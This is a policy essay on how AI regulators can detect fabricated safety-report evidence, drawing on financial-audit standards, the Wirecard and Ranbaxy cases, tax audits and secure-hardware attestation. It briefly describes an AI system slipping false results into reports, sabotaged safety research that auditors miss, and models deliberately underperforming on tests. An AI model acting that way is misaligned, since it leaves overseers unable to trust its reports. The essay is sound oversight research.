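Careful readings are still good evidence against omissions. The hypothetical figures below show how the same reading can work well on incomplete reports but fail on fabricated ones.

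| | Sound | Incomplete | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before the reading | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance that a report looks complete and consistent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reports that pass | 63 | 6 | 9 |

Of the 78 reports that pass, about 8% are incomplete, down from 20%. The share of fabricated reports rises from 10% to about 12%, because most of the reports that the reading removed were not fabricated. There are still seven sound reports for every fabricated one.

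Fabricated reports may even look tidier than honest ones, which have to include tests that broke halfway through. If 99% of fabricated reports looked complete, 6.4 sound reports would pass for every fabricated one. That shift is far too small to justify treating a tidy report as suspicious, and if reviewers did so, developers would soon learn to include a few flaws.

Checking claims one by one adds little if each check only compares one part of the developer's account with another. Take the 80-claim report again, with two false claims, 40 random checks and a starting confidence of 50%. When each check had an 80% chance of exposing a false claim, a pass raised confidence to 0.74. Against well-made inventions the chance might be only 10%. An unreliable report then passes with probability

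q = 0.247 + 0.506 × 0.9 + 0.247 × 0.81 ≈ 0.90,

and the predictive value of a pass is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 0.53. Forty checks have moved the reader by three percentage points.

The next table compares this with other ways to spend the reviewer's time. In the case where the reviewer concentrates on the eight claims that the conclusion depends on, those eight include both false claims.

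| What the reviewer checks | Chance that checking a false claim exposes it | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 80 claims, at random | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| All 80 claims | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 5 of the 8 claims the conclusion depends on | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 10 of the 80 claims, at random | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 5 of the 8 claims the conclusion depends on | 0.9 | 0.86 |

Ten checks that examine the underlying evidence are slightly more effective against fabrication than 80 shallow checks that examine only the text. Choosing the right claims to check helps a lot against ordinary errors, but it does almost nothing against fabrication until the checks themselves improve. The calculation also overstates the value of the shallow checks because it assumes that they fail independently, which is unlikely if the same forged log supports both false claims.

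### How financial auditors separate error from fraud

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions, revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, in 2025. The new version applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). For companies that use the calendar year as their financial year, it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts.

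*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), classifies a false figure as fraud if the action behind it was intentional and as error otherwise. This differs from the distinction between fabricated and incomplete documentation, because a finance director who deliberately leaves a loss out of the accounts commits fraud under ISA 240 without inventing anything.

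An AI regulator needs both distinctions. It needs to consider intent when deciding how to punish a developer, but reviewers can rarely see intent, and ISA 240 says that auditors struggle to tell fraud from error in matters of judgement such as estimates. The regulator needs to consider whether a report contains invented evidence earlier, when deciding where to look. A reviewer who suspects an omission can ask for the missing document, but one who suspects an invention gains little from another document by the same author.

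ISA 240 also tells auditors to recognise that procedures effective against errors may not work against fraud. People who commit fraud may forge records, lie to the auditor or collude, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Senior managers are harder to catch than other employees because they can often alter records or override controls. In an AI company, the equivalent would be an executive with authority over both the test results and the staff who store them.

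Auditors and their regulators disagree about how far to trust documents. The version of ISA 240 still in force in early December 2026 lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) deleted the sentence allowing this from the new version. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper, records that accounting firms generally objected, fearing that readers would infer a wider duty to authenticate documents. Audit regulators generally wanted the board to go further and remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. The board left that question to the team revising its standards on evidence, and published proposals on evidence for consultation in August (IAASB, 2026).

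The deletion changes less than it seems to, because auditors have no duty to carry out procedures designed to find forgeries. They must investigate once they come to believe that a document may not be authentic, for example by contacting the third party it supposedly came from or bringing in an expert. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text lists warning signs such as serial numbers out of sequence, unusual formatting, and a file last edited after its supposed completion date. A good forger avoids all of them, so an auditor could follow the standard carefully and never find a reason to investigate.

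This rule is defensible for the thousands of invoices in an ordinary audit, but it would be too weak for the few test results used to decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release. An office reviewing safety reports should check whether those results are authentic even when nothing about them looks wrong.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

The accounting firm EY had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company and one of the 30 companies in the country's main share index, for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard supposedly held in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the documents showing the money were false. Within days Wirecard admitted that the balances probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

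Wirecard's accounts gave a figure for the missing money, and documents supported it, so a reader would have found no gap. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums the bank supposedly held, relying instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

EY described an elaborate fraud by several parties that even strong audit procedures might miss. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Both accounts can be true, since a skilful forgery is easier to sustain when nobody contacts the bank.

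EY's long clean record gave investors less assurance than it appeared to. If each of ten annual audits had an independent 10% chance of exposing the false balances, there was about a 65% chance that at least one would. If all ten relied on the same kinds of document, the chance might have been little more than 10%. Similarly, when a developer's safety reports have passed several readings by the same method, those readings give less assurance than they appear to.

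KPMG, another accounting firm, came closer to detecting the fraud when Wirecard's supervisory board hired it for a special audit. In April 2020 it reported that it could not obtain enough evidence to verify some of the company's reported business. This did not prove fraud, but it was more useful than a pass. An office that lets reviewers record only "false statement found" or "no false statement found" would lose this information. It should add a third result, "unable to verify", and not count it as a pass.

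### Whether language models make invention cheaper

Writing false evidence used to take time. To support an invented table with 400 transcripts in each of three languages, a developer's employee who spent five minutes per transcript would need 100 hours. A language model could write 1,200 transcripts of 700 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) for about $13, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. It could also vary the wording, include some plausible failures and keep the totals consistent with the table.

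The same tools should make honest documentation cheaper. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) forecast that future AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports from the results, watch for incidents and prepare disclosures to regulators. They suggest that proper use of such a system could count as evidence that the company complied. That would work only if an official could confirm that the system had read real test results, because a system given invented results would produce a well-organised false report.

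Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to fabrication than labour, so the labour that language models save probably matters less than their ability to replace people who might talk. A developer that stands to gain $50 million from an early release could already afford 100 hours of an employee's time, but everyone who helps with a fabrication might later report it. If ten people know and each has a 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With two people, it is about 10%. A dishonest manager could therefore lower the risk of exposure by using a language model instead of staff. The manager's requests to the model might leave records, but the company would control those too.

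Companies can produce empty paperwork without advanced AI, as a dispute over the compliance firm Delve illustrates. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain certificates and reports about how they protect data. One example is a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. An anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's customers made serious accusations against the compliance firm in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026).

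DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and evidence of tests and processes that never happened. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver says the author's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. DeepDelver also claims that the product contained almost no real AI and consisted largely of forms Delve had already filled in.

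Delve denied issuing compliance reports. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the company said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that it supplies teams with templates for documenting their processes, not pre-filled evidence. DeepDelver called this reply clumsy and brazen, and said it left several accusations unanswered. Blasting News reports no court or regulatory finding on either account, so the case is evidence of how such a scheme could work but does not prove that one existed.

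A leaked spreadsheet allegedly showed that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, down to the same grammatical errors, with only the name, logo and signature changed. Someone reading a single report could not have seen this. Shared templates could innocently explain some of the repetition, since standard wording is normal in audit reports, but identical descriptions of events at different companies would be much harder to explain. An office that receives many safety reports can easily compare them, but using a language model to reword each one would remove the repeated text.

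### Fabrication in AI safety reports

None of the outside reviews of Anthropic's and DeepMind's documents established that a developer had invented evidence. Reviewers did find errors, gaps and disputed arguments: a mistaken answer about training, a survey summary that overlooked a missing response, and a safety case with undefined terms. Anthropic also admitted a failed safeguard, since its biological weapons filters had not covered contractors' conversations, but nobody has shown that the company invented results to conceal the failure.

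The absence of proven cases is only weak evidence that fabrication is rare. If a review had a 5% chance of exposing a fabrication, reviews of four fabricated reports would miss all four 81% of the time. Nothing suggests that the four documents actually reviewed were fabricated, but reviews like these could not have ruled it out. No sound basis yet exists for estimating how common fabrication is.

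If AI systems run the tests and compile the results, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, a faulty or misaligned system could also put false results into a report without any employee knowing. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 auditors of varying experience, given 90 minutes per project, did little better than chance at recognising deliberately corrupted research.

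ISA 240 doesn't obviously cover this case, because it defines fraud as an intentional act by people. A fine would deter it only by making developers check their own systems more carefully. But a reviewer faces much the same problem as with a dishonest employee. The evidence is false but fits the report, and the people answering questions about it may sound sincere, as they would be in this case.

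### What one proven fabrication should change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a policy for this situation since 1991. It adopted the Application Integrity Policy after investigators found that makers of generic drugs had bribed officials and submitted false data. If the FDA finds that a company's conduct casts serious doubt on its data, it can suspend scientific review of the affected applications while it assesses whether the data are valid. The company normally has to identify the people involved, hire an outside expert to audit its applications, and carry out a plan to correct the problem. The policy also covers data made unreliable by a pattern of careless errors, so the FDA doesn't always have to prove intent.

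In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to the drug company Ranbaxy's factory in Paonta Sahib, India. It said the factory had falsified data in approved and pending applications, and it stopped reviewing pending applications that relied on data from there. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to felony charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. This is a documented case of invented compliance evidence, unlike the accusations against Delve.

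The FDA normally reviews a company's data on the assumption that they are genuine, but after the finding, the policy requires the company to show that they are.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one developer in 20 tolerates fabrication and invents a fifth of its claims, while at each of the other 19 a rogue employee invents one claim in a thousand. A randomly chosen claim then has about a 1% chance of being invented. If a reviewer proves that a randomly chosen claim was invented, there is a 91% chance that it came from the developer that tolerates fabrication, and the chance that the next claim from the same developer is also invented rises to about 18%.

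Finding an honest error should raise suspicion much less than finding an invention, because every developer makes some errors. If half of developers get 2% of their claims wrong and half get 4% wrong, finding one error raises the chance that the next claim is wrong only from 3% to 3.3%. The sharp rise after an invention assumes that honest developers almost never invent anything. If a regulator labelled ordinary mistakes as fabrication, the label would no longer separate honest developers from dishonest ones, and the regulator would end up distrusting nearly all of them.

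How widely the office should extend its distrust depends on who was responsible. If one tester invented the results for one language, the office should not rely on anything that tester produced until someone has checked it. If somebody altered the shared logging system that the results came from, every claim based on that system is in doubt. If an executive ordered the fabrication, the office should re-examine all the company's current reports. Similarly, under ISA 240, auditors ordinarily treat even a small fraud by senior management as material.

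AI regulators couldn't directly copy the FDA's main sanction, which is to suspend its review. A company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a suspended review costs the company sales. Developers in Europe, California and New York can release models without waiting for an official to approve a safety report. If the AI Office stopped reviewing a developer's reports after finding a fabrication, the developer would benefit. The office would instead have to treat the affected claims as unsupported, set a deadline for new evidence, and use its power to restrict the model if the developer failed to provide any.

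### The costs of suspicion

An office that treated every developer as a suspect from the start might avoid being fooled, but it would make many false accusations. Suppose one report in 20 is fabricated, and a forensic test flags 60% of fabricated reports and 10% of honest ones. In a batch of 20 reports, the test flags on average 0.6 fabricated reports and 1.9 honest ones, so about three in four flags are wrong. If the office acted only when a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged the report, about a third of its accusations would still be wrong, and it would catch only 36% of the fabrications.

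A flag should therefore lead to more work, not a public statement. An honest developer could lose customers even if a suspicion only leaked. Financial auditors similarly must investigate suspected fraud, but they leave it to courts and other authorities to decide whether anyone has broken the law.

Suspicion also produces paperwork, because a developer that expects an accusation will document every decision, add appendices and have lawyers approve each sentence. Some of these records will be useful, but the extra claims mean that the same number of random checks covers a smaller share of the report, and AI makes claims much easier to write than to verify. American environmental reviews show how large such documents can become. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government estimate that the average environmental impact statement took 1,675 days to complete, at a cost of $250,000 to $2 million.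 They don't attribute this to distrust, so the figures illustrate the possible scale more than the effect of suspicion.

The loss of candour could be worse. METR's reviews relied on Anthropic's staff answering questions openly. An employee who feared that any correction might look like a confession would say less, or would refer METR to a lawyer. The office would then catch fewer honest errors and omissions because it was looking harder for fabrications, which it has good reason to think are less common and which questioning rarely exposes.

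When the IAASB revised ISA 240, some respondents wanted it to require a "suspicious mindset". The IAASB's staff paper explains that the board refused because this would blur the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic one. But the board also removed references to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty. Auditors are now supposed to begin with no opinion of that honesty, and they must design their procedures without favouring evidence for or against management's claims.

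A neutral procedure suits AI regulators better than either trust or suspicion, provided it includes some checks that could expose a forgery. Regulators can test authenticity in every deep review, as a laboratory might test every athlete's sample after a race. Developers then have no reason to take the tests as an accusation, and their staff can keep admitting mistakes.

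## Checking reports against evidence the developer does not control

A good authenticity check is easy for an honest developer to pass and hard for a dishonest one. Asking for five sample transcripts is a poor check, because a language model can write them in a minute. Asking the developer's cloud provider how much computing the reported tests used is a better one. An honest developer only has to sign a letter allowing the provider to answer, but a dishonest one has to persuade another company to lie.

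Suppose 95% of honest developers would pass either check. Of dishonest developers, 90% would pass if the auditor asked them for transcripts, and 20% would pass if the auditor questioned the provider. By Bayes' rule, good transcripts multiply the odds that the developer is honest by about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and a matching answer from the provider multiplies them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20).

Developers can also make their reports easier to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked them to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that other people can use evidence and arguments to judge as more or less likely to be true. "We ran this test 500 times on this version between 3 and 9 March" qualifies because test logs, computing records and staff accounts could each show it to be false, whereas "We tested the model thoroughly" hardly does.

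### Independent records and Danish taxes

The best evidence that independent records limit false reporting comes from income tax. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

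The tax authority learns about some income from a third party, such as an employer, as well as from the taxpayer. It learns about the rest only if the taxpayer declares it. In the 2010 working paper on the experiment, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of income, so the overall rate was about 2%. The self-reported 5% accounted for almost nine-tenths of the evasion.

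People were not randomly assigned to types of income, so some of the gap may reflect who chooses work that no employer reports. But differences in honesty alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Audits probably also miss more evasion where there is no outside record, which would make the true gap even wider.

The randomised parts of the experiment also support the case for review. People the authority had audited later declared substantially more self-reported income. The letters also raised the self-reported income people declared, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

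Most of a safety report is like self-reported income, because the developer runs the tests, stores the logs and writes the summary, and the regulator receives no copy from anyone else. The regulator couldn't get outside records for 95% of a report, but it could start by seeking them for the claims that the conclusion depends on.

### Re-running tests and asking third parties

To re-run a developer's tests, reviewers need the released version of the model, the test questions, the scoring code and the settings. They should draw a random sample of tests after the developer has submitted its report, run them and compare the scores. An honest developer already has all these files, so the check mostly takes the reviewers' own time. If a developer invented the results of four tests out of 40 and reviewers re-run ten, they have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four.

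The developer can still manipulate whatever the reviewers leave out. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves a version of this for audits of whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Some manipulation is unavoidable unless the auditor can certify nearly all the cases that the company could manipulate. In the paper's experiments, though, the manipulation was much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

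A re-run can also give misleading results if the developer supplies a safer model than the one its customers use. Reviewers can guard against this by sending some of the same questions from an ordinary customer account that the developer can't link to them. If the answers differ markedly, the reviewers should find out why. This check works only for the public version, so it can't confirm results from a model with its safeguards switched off.

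Direct confirmation means asking an outside party about a fact in the report. An outside evaluator can tell reviewers which version of the model it tested, how long it spent testing, and what it found. A cloud provider can say how many chips the developer used and when, and a staffing agency can say how many hours of expert testing it billed. Each confirmation letter might take a few hours, including follow-up.

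Reviewers should find contact details themselves for anyone they ask to confirm a claim, and have the reply sent straight to them, since Wirecard's auditors relied for years on documents that came through the company and its trustee. They should also ask open questions, such as "How many hours did you spend testing the model?", because a busy employee asked to confirm that it was 600 hours may say yes without checking.

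Direct confirmation fails if the third party colludes with the developer, and it is weaker if the third party depends on the developer for business. Confidentiality agreements may also stop an evaluator from answering, so regulators should require developers to waive them for the regulator's questions. A cloud provider may know how much computing a customer used but not what it was used for. Some developers, including Google, run their own data centres, so there may be no outside provider to ask.

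### Logs, interviews and visits

Charnock and colleagues say developers could share evaluation transcripts, records of attempts to draw out a model's capabilities, and logs of AI agents' internal work. Reviewers should choose which records to check themselves. They can ask for a full index of runs, draw 20 at random, and watch an employee retrieve them from the original storage system. This might take two reviewers a day, plus time to read the transcripts.

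A short deadline does little to stop a developer from inventing transcripts with a language model. Making them match other records is harder, such as when the chips were busy, which accounts started each run and how much the computing cost. Reviewers should compare the transcripts with at least one record stored by a different team, preferably at a different company. The check fails if the developer leaves unfavourable runs out of the index and they appear in no other record.

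Separate interviews work in a similar way. Two reviewers might interview four employees for an hour each on the same day, before the employees can compare answers. The reviewers should ask about small details that nobody would think to rehearse, such as which run crashed or who decided to repeat it.

Honest people also misremember things. Suppose two honest employees who ran a test together agree on any given detail 90% of the time, and two who are inventing their answers agree half the time. Over ten details, the honest pair will disagree once on average and the dishonest pair five times. Reviewers who treated a single disagreement as proof of lying would wrongly accuse honest pairs about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Interviews fail if the employees have rehearsed thoroughly, are afraid to speak, or don't know that an AI system produced the false results.

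A visit at short notice gives a developer less time to prepare. Reviewers could arrive with a day's warning, choose a test from the report and ask the usual staff to run it while they watch. If nobody can find the scoring code, or the run takes ten times as long as the report implies, something is wrong. Short-notice inspections are part of AAL-4, the highest of the proposed audit levels.

Evidence from ordinary fraud gives some support for surprise checks. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of Association of Certified Fraud Examiners members about cases they have investigated, found that surprise audits were among the controls associated with lower losses and faster detection. This is only a correlation, and organisations that pay for surprise audits probably have other good controls too. Surprise visits also suit warehouses better than AI companies, because staff can alter or delete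 digital files remotely while reviewers wait to be let in. Reviewers should therefore ask the developer to preserve its records, and take digital fingerprints of them, before they visit.

### Records that a developer cannot easily rewrite

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. Before a test, the developer sends the office the hashes of its test plan, questions, scoring rule and model. Afterwards, it hands over the plan, and the office checks that the plan still produces the same hash.

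Having a developer commit to a test plan before running the test costs almost nothing, and it prevents the developer from changing the scoring rule after seeing the results. But a developer could secretly run the test before committing to a plan, or commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that went well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. The office should ask for the result of every commitment it has received. It also needs computing records or logs to find tests that the developer never registered.

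A commitment can't show that a result is true, because a developer can commit to invented logs. Secure hardware addresses this by producing a signed record of the test itself. The test runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses them to derive a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for it.
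2. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. The office and the developer each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. Anyone can calculate the expected hashes by rebuilding the software from its public source code.
4. If the hashes match, the developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave and the office sends its encrypted questions.
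5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and signs a statement that links them to the hashes of the model and the test.

The fifth step follows the design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which also includes a public log of results and a way for users to verify that the model answering them is the one the auditors tested.

A zero-knowledge proof can link a score to a model without relying on a chip manufacturer. The developer commits to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, then runs the test and produces a proof that the calculation was correct. Reviewers can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an accepted proof shows that the committed weights give a stated value, such as an average prediction error, on stated test sequences. If another AI model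 has to judge whether each answer is dangerous, the developer would also need to prove that the judging model's calculations were correct.

### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so they ran a compressed version of the model on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Most of this 48-fold difference came from the type of processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost.

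Newer graphics processors can run enclaves, and Trask and colleagues used one in a pilot published in November 2026. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. Many of the researchers work for Google, so an independent team should repeat the pilot, but it was much more realistic than earlier trials with tiny models.

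Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 paper for an overhead of less than 5%. Later measurements vary more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two models on one chip of the kind used in the Google pilot. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a newer chip, the B200, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for the vendor Confidential.ai and measured only performance, assuming the hardware was secure. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed the attestation step, and *NanoZK* (2026) timed the checking of zero-knowledge proofs.

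| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Cost of an enclave on ordinary processors | 48 times the cost on a graphics processor without an enclave |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Delay in answering requests | About 21% to 30% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Loss of speed when running a model on B200 chips | About 1% to 3% if well configured, 30% to 40% if not |
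| *EnclaveX* | Time to attest the processor and graphics chip | About 1.2 seconds |
| *NanoZK* | Time to check a proof for a 12-layer model | About 22 milliseconds |

Even a 40% overhead would be affordable for most safety tests. The enclave would add $600 to the cost of a $1,500 test, which is less than the cost of a week of one reviewer's time. Setting up the software and agreeing on its terms will probably cost more than the computing.

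The zero-knowledge figure covers only checking the proof. The developer must first produce it, and Schnabl and colleagues describe this type of verification as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Frontier models are also far larger than the 12-layer model that *NanoZK* timed. Enclaves therefore look more practical for frontier models over the next few years.

### What a valid proof leaves open

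An attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer to protect its keys and to write sound firmware, some of which outsiders can't inspect. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. But researchers have found technical attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a false result would require breaking every enclave. The drawback is that breaking any one enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

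Even if the hardware works, the test may be poor. A model might score 2% on a hacking test because it is bad at hacking, because the evaluators gave it no useful tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The signed record would look the same in all three cases. The record also can't show that the developer ran every test it should have.

Testing a compressed model can also understate what the full model can do. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiments, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They attribute the gap to the compressed model's lower precision and a difference in context size, the amount of text the model could handle at once. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a valid attestation could therefore make the full model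 look safer than it is.

Reviewers also need to know whether the tested model is the one in use, with the same instructions and filters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in Microsoft's cloud service Azure that could help. The system publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, and users can verify that the service complies with it.

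Reviewers can't use secure hardware to confirm many of the claims in a safety report, such as that executives took a warning seriously or that staff would shut a model down in an emergency. But the hardware would save them time on claims about test results, and they could spend that time on these other claims.

### Information that review hours do not buy

An employee who saw a colleague invent test results can tell a regulator more in ten minutes than reviewers might learn in 350 hours. The regulator can't control when such tips arrive, but it can make it easier and safer for people to come forward.

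Organisations most often discover fraud by their own staff through tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A tip was the first sign of fraud in 43% of them, followed by internal audit in 15% and management review in 13%. External audit was the first sign in only about 2%, although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their financial statements. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied about a third.

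The survey asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. It therefore excludes frauds that nobody discovered, including those that a tip might have exposed but didn't, so its figures don't mean that tips would expose 43% of fabricated safety reports. Internal auditors made up 22% of the respondents and external auditors 2%, which may have affected the ranking.

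The survey also covers only fraud against the employer. A fabricated safety report would usually benefit the employer, at least for a while. Colleagues who own shares in the company might lose more by reporting it than by reporting someone who stole laptops. When whistleblowers in ACFE's cases went to a person instead of a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor. In an AI company, the supervisor might have ordered the fabrication.

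California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a reasonable belief that the company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates. But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor hired to write transcripts would have to rely on other laws.

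Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects people beyond a developer's current employees, including contractors, former employees and people who work for suppliers.

A trusted reporting channel could make a large difference when many people know about a fabrication. If ten people know, doubling each person's chance of reporting it from 5% to 10% raises the chance that at least one does from about 40% to 65%. If only two people know, the same doubling raises that chance from about 10% to 19%, so an office still needs checks of its own.

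### One claim, checked in three ways

Suppose a developer claims in its safety report that it ran a dangerous-capability test 500 times. In each run, the model tried to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeded in ten, or 2%. The developer concludes that the model is too unreliable to be useful to attackers.

A reviewer who checks only the text can confirm that ten out of 500 is 2%, that every table gives the same number of runs and that the sample transcripts match the description. This might take an hour and would expose an arithmetic error, but the report could pass the same checks if the developer had invented all 500 runs.

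A reviewer who checks the logs might find 560 runs, including 60 that the developer discarded as faulty. The model succeeded in 30 of those 60. If the discarded runs were valid, the success rate was 40 out of 560, or about 7%. The reviewer would then have shown that the report was selective, even though every published figure was true.

If the developer had run the test only 50 times and had no transcripts for the other 450 runs, a random draw of five would almost certainly include a missing one. If it had fabricated those transcripts, an auditor might find nothing wrong with the five drawn. A cloud provider's records might still reveal the difference. If each real run used about 200,000 tokens, the full test would have needed 100 million tokens and the 50 real runs only 10 million.

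Suppose the reviewer re-runs the test 100 times and treats six or more successes as a warning. If the true rate is 2%, this gives a false alarm less than 2% of the time. The chance of a warning is about 38% if the true rate is 5%, and a warning is almost certain if the rate is 20%. Running the test 500 times, with 18 or more successes as the warning, would raise the chance of detecting a 5% rate to about 94%, with a similar false alarm rate. At $15 per million tokens, those 500 runs would cost about $1,500 in computing.

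| Check | What it can establish | What the developer could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The figures and descriptions agree | Invented every run |
| Logs chosen by the reviewer | How many runs the developer recorded, and which it discarded | Written false logs or left runs out of the index |
| Logs compared with the cloud provider's records | Whether the developer used enough computing for 500 runs | Used the computing for something else |
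| Re-run on the released model | Whether the success rate is about 2% under the same conditions | Guessed the right figure without running the test, or chosen a test that was too easy for the model to fail |

A re-run that reproduces the reported figure can't show that the developer ran the test 500 times. A developer that knew its model well might have invented a figure that happened to be right. The model would then be about as safe on this measure as the report claimed, but the office would have little reason to trust the developer's other figures. A re-run is therefore the better check when the office has to decide quickly whether to act on a dangerous model. The office would learn more from the logs when deciding how far to trust the rest of the report.

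## When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

Pulling logs, interviewing staff and re-running tests take more staff time than most regulators have, so some governments are turning to private auditors. If the developer pays for the audit, the regulator's budget no longer limits the number of audits. Using private auditors also lets people who already know how to test frontier models do the work without joining the civil service.

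When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the regulator has to judge the auditor's report as well as the developer's. The auditor might have spent a week reading the safety report or months examining the logs, and in either case might be reluctant to upset the company that hired it.

Suppose half of all safety reports are reliable, and a careful auditor passes every reliable report and 40% of the unreliable ones. A report that passes then has a 71% chance of being reliable. If half of all auditors are careful, the other half pass everything, and developers are assigned one at random, that chance falls to 59%. If developers choose their own auditors, those with unreliable reports will all choose a lenient one, and the chance falls to 50%. The regulator would then learn nothing from a pass unless it knew which auditors were lenient.

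### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where targeted factory inspections were also studied. Its High Court created an audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

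The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when one at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

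*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half continued under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.

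In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

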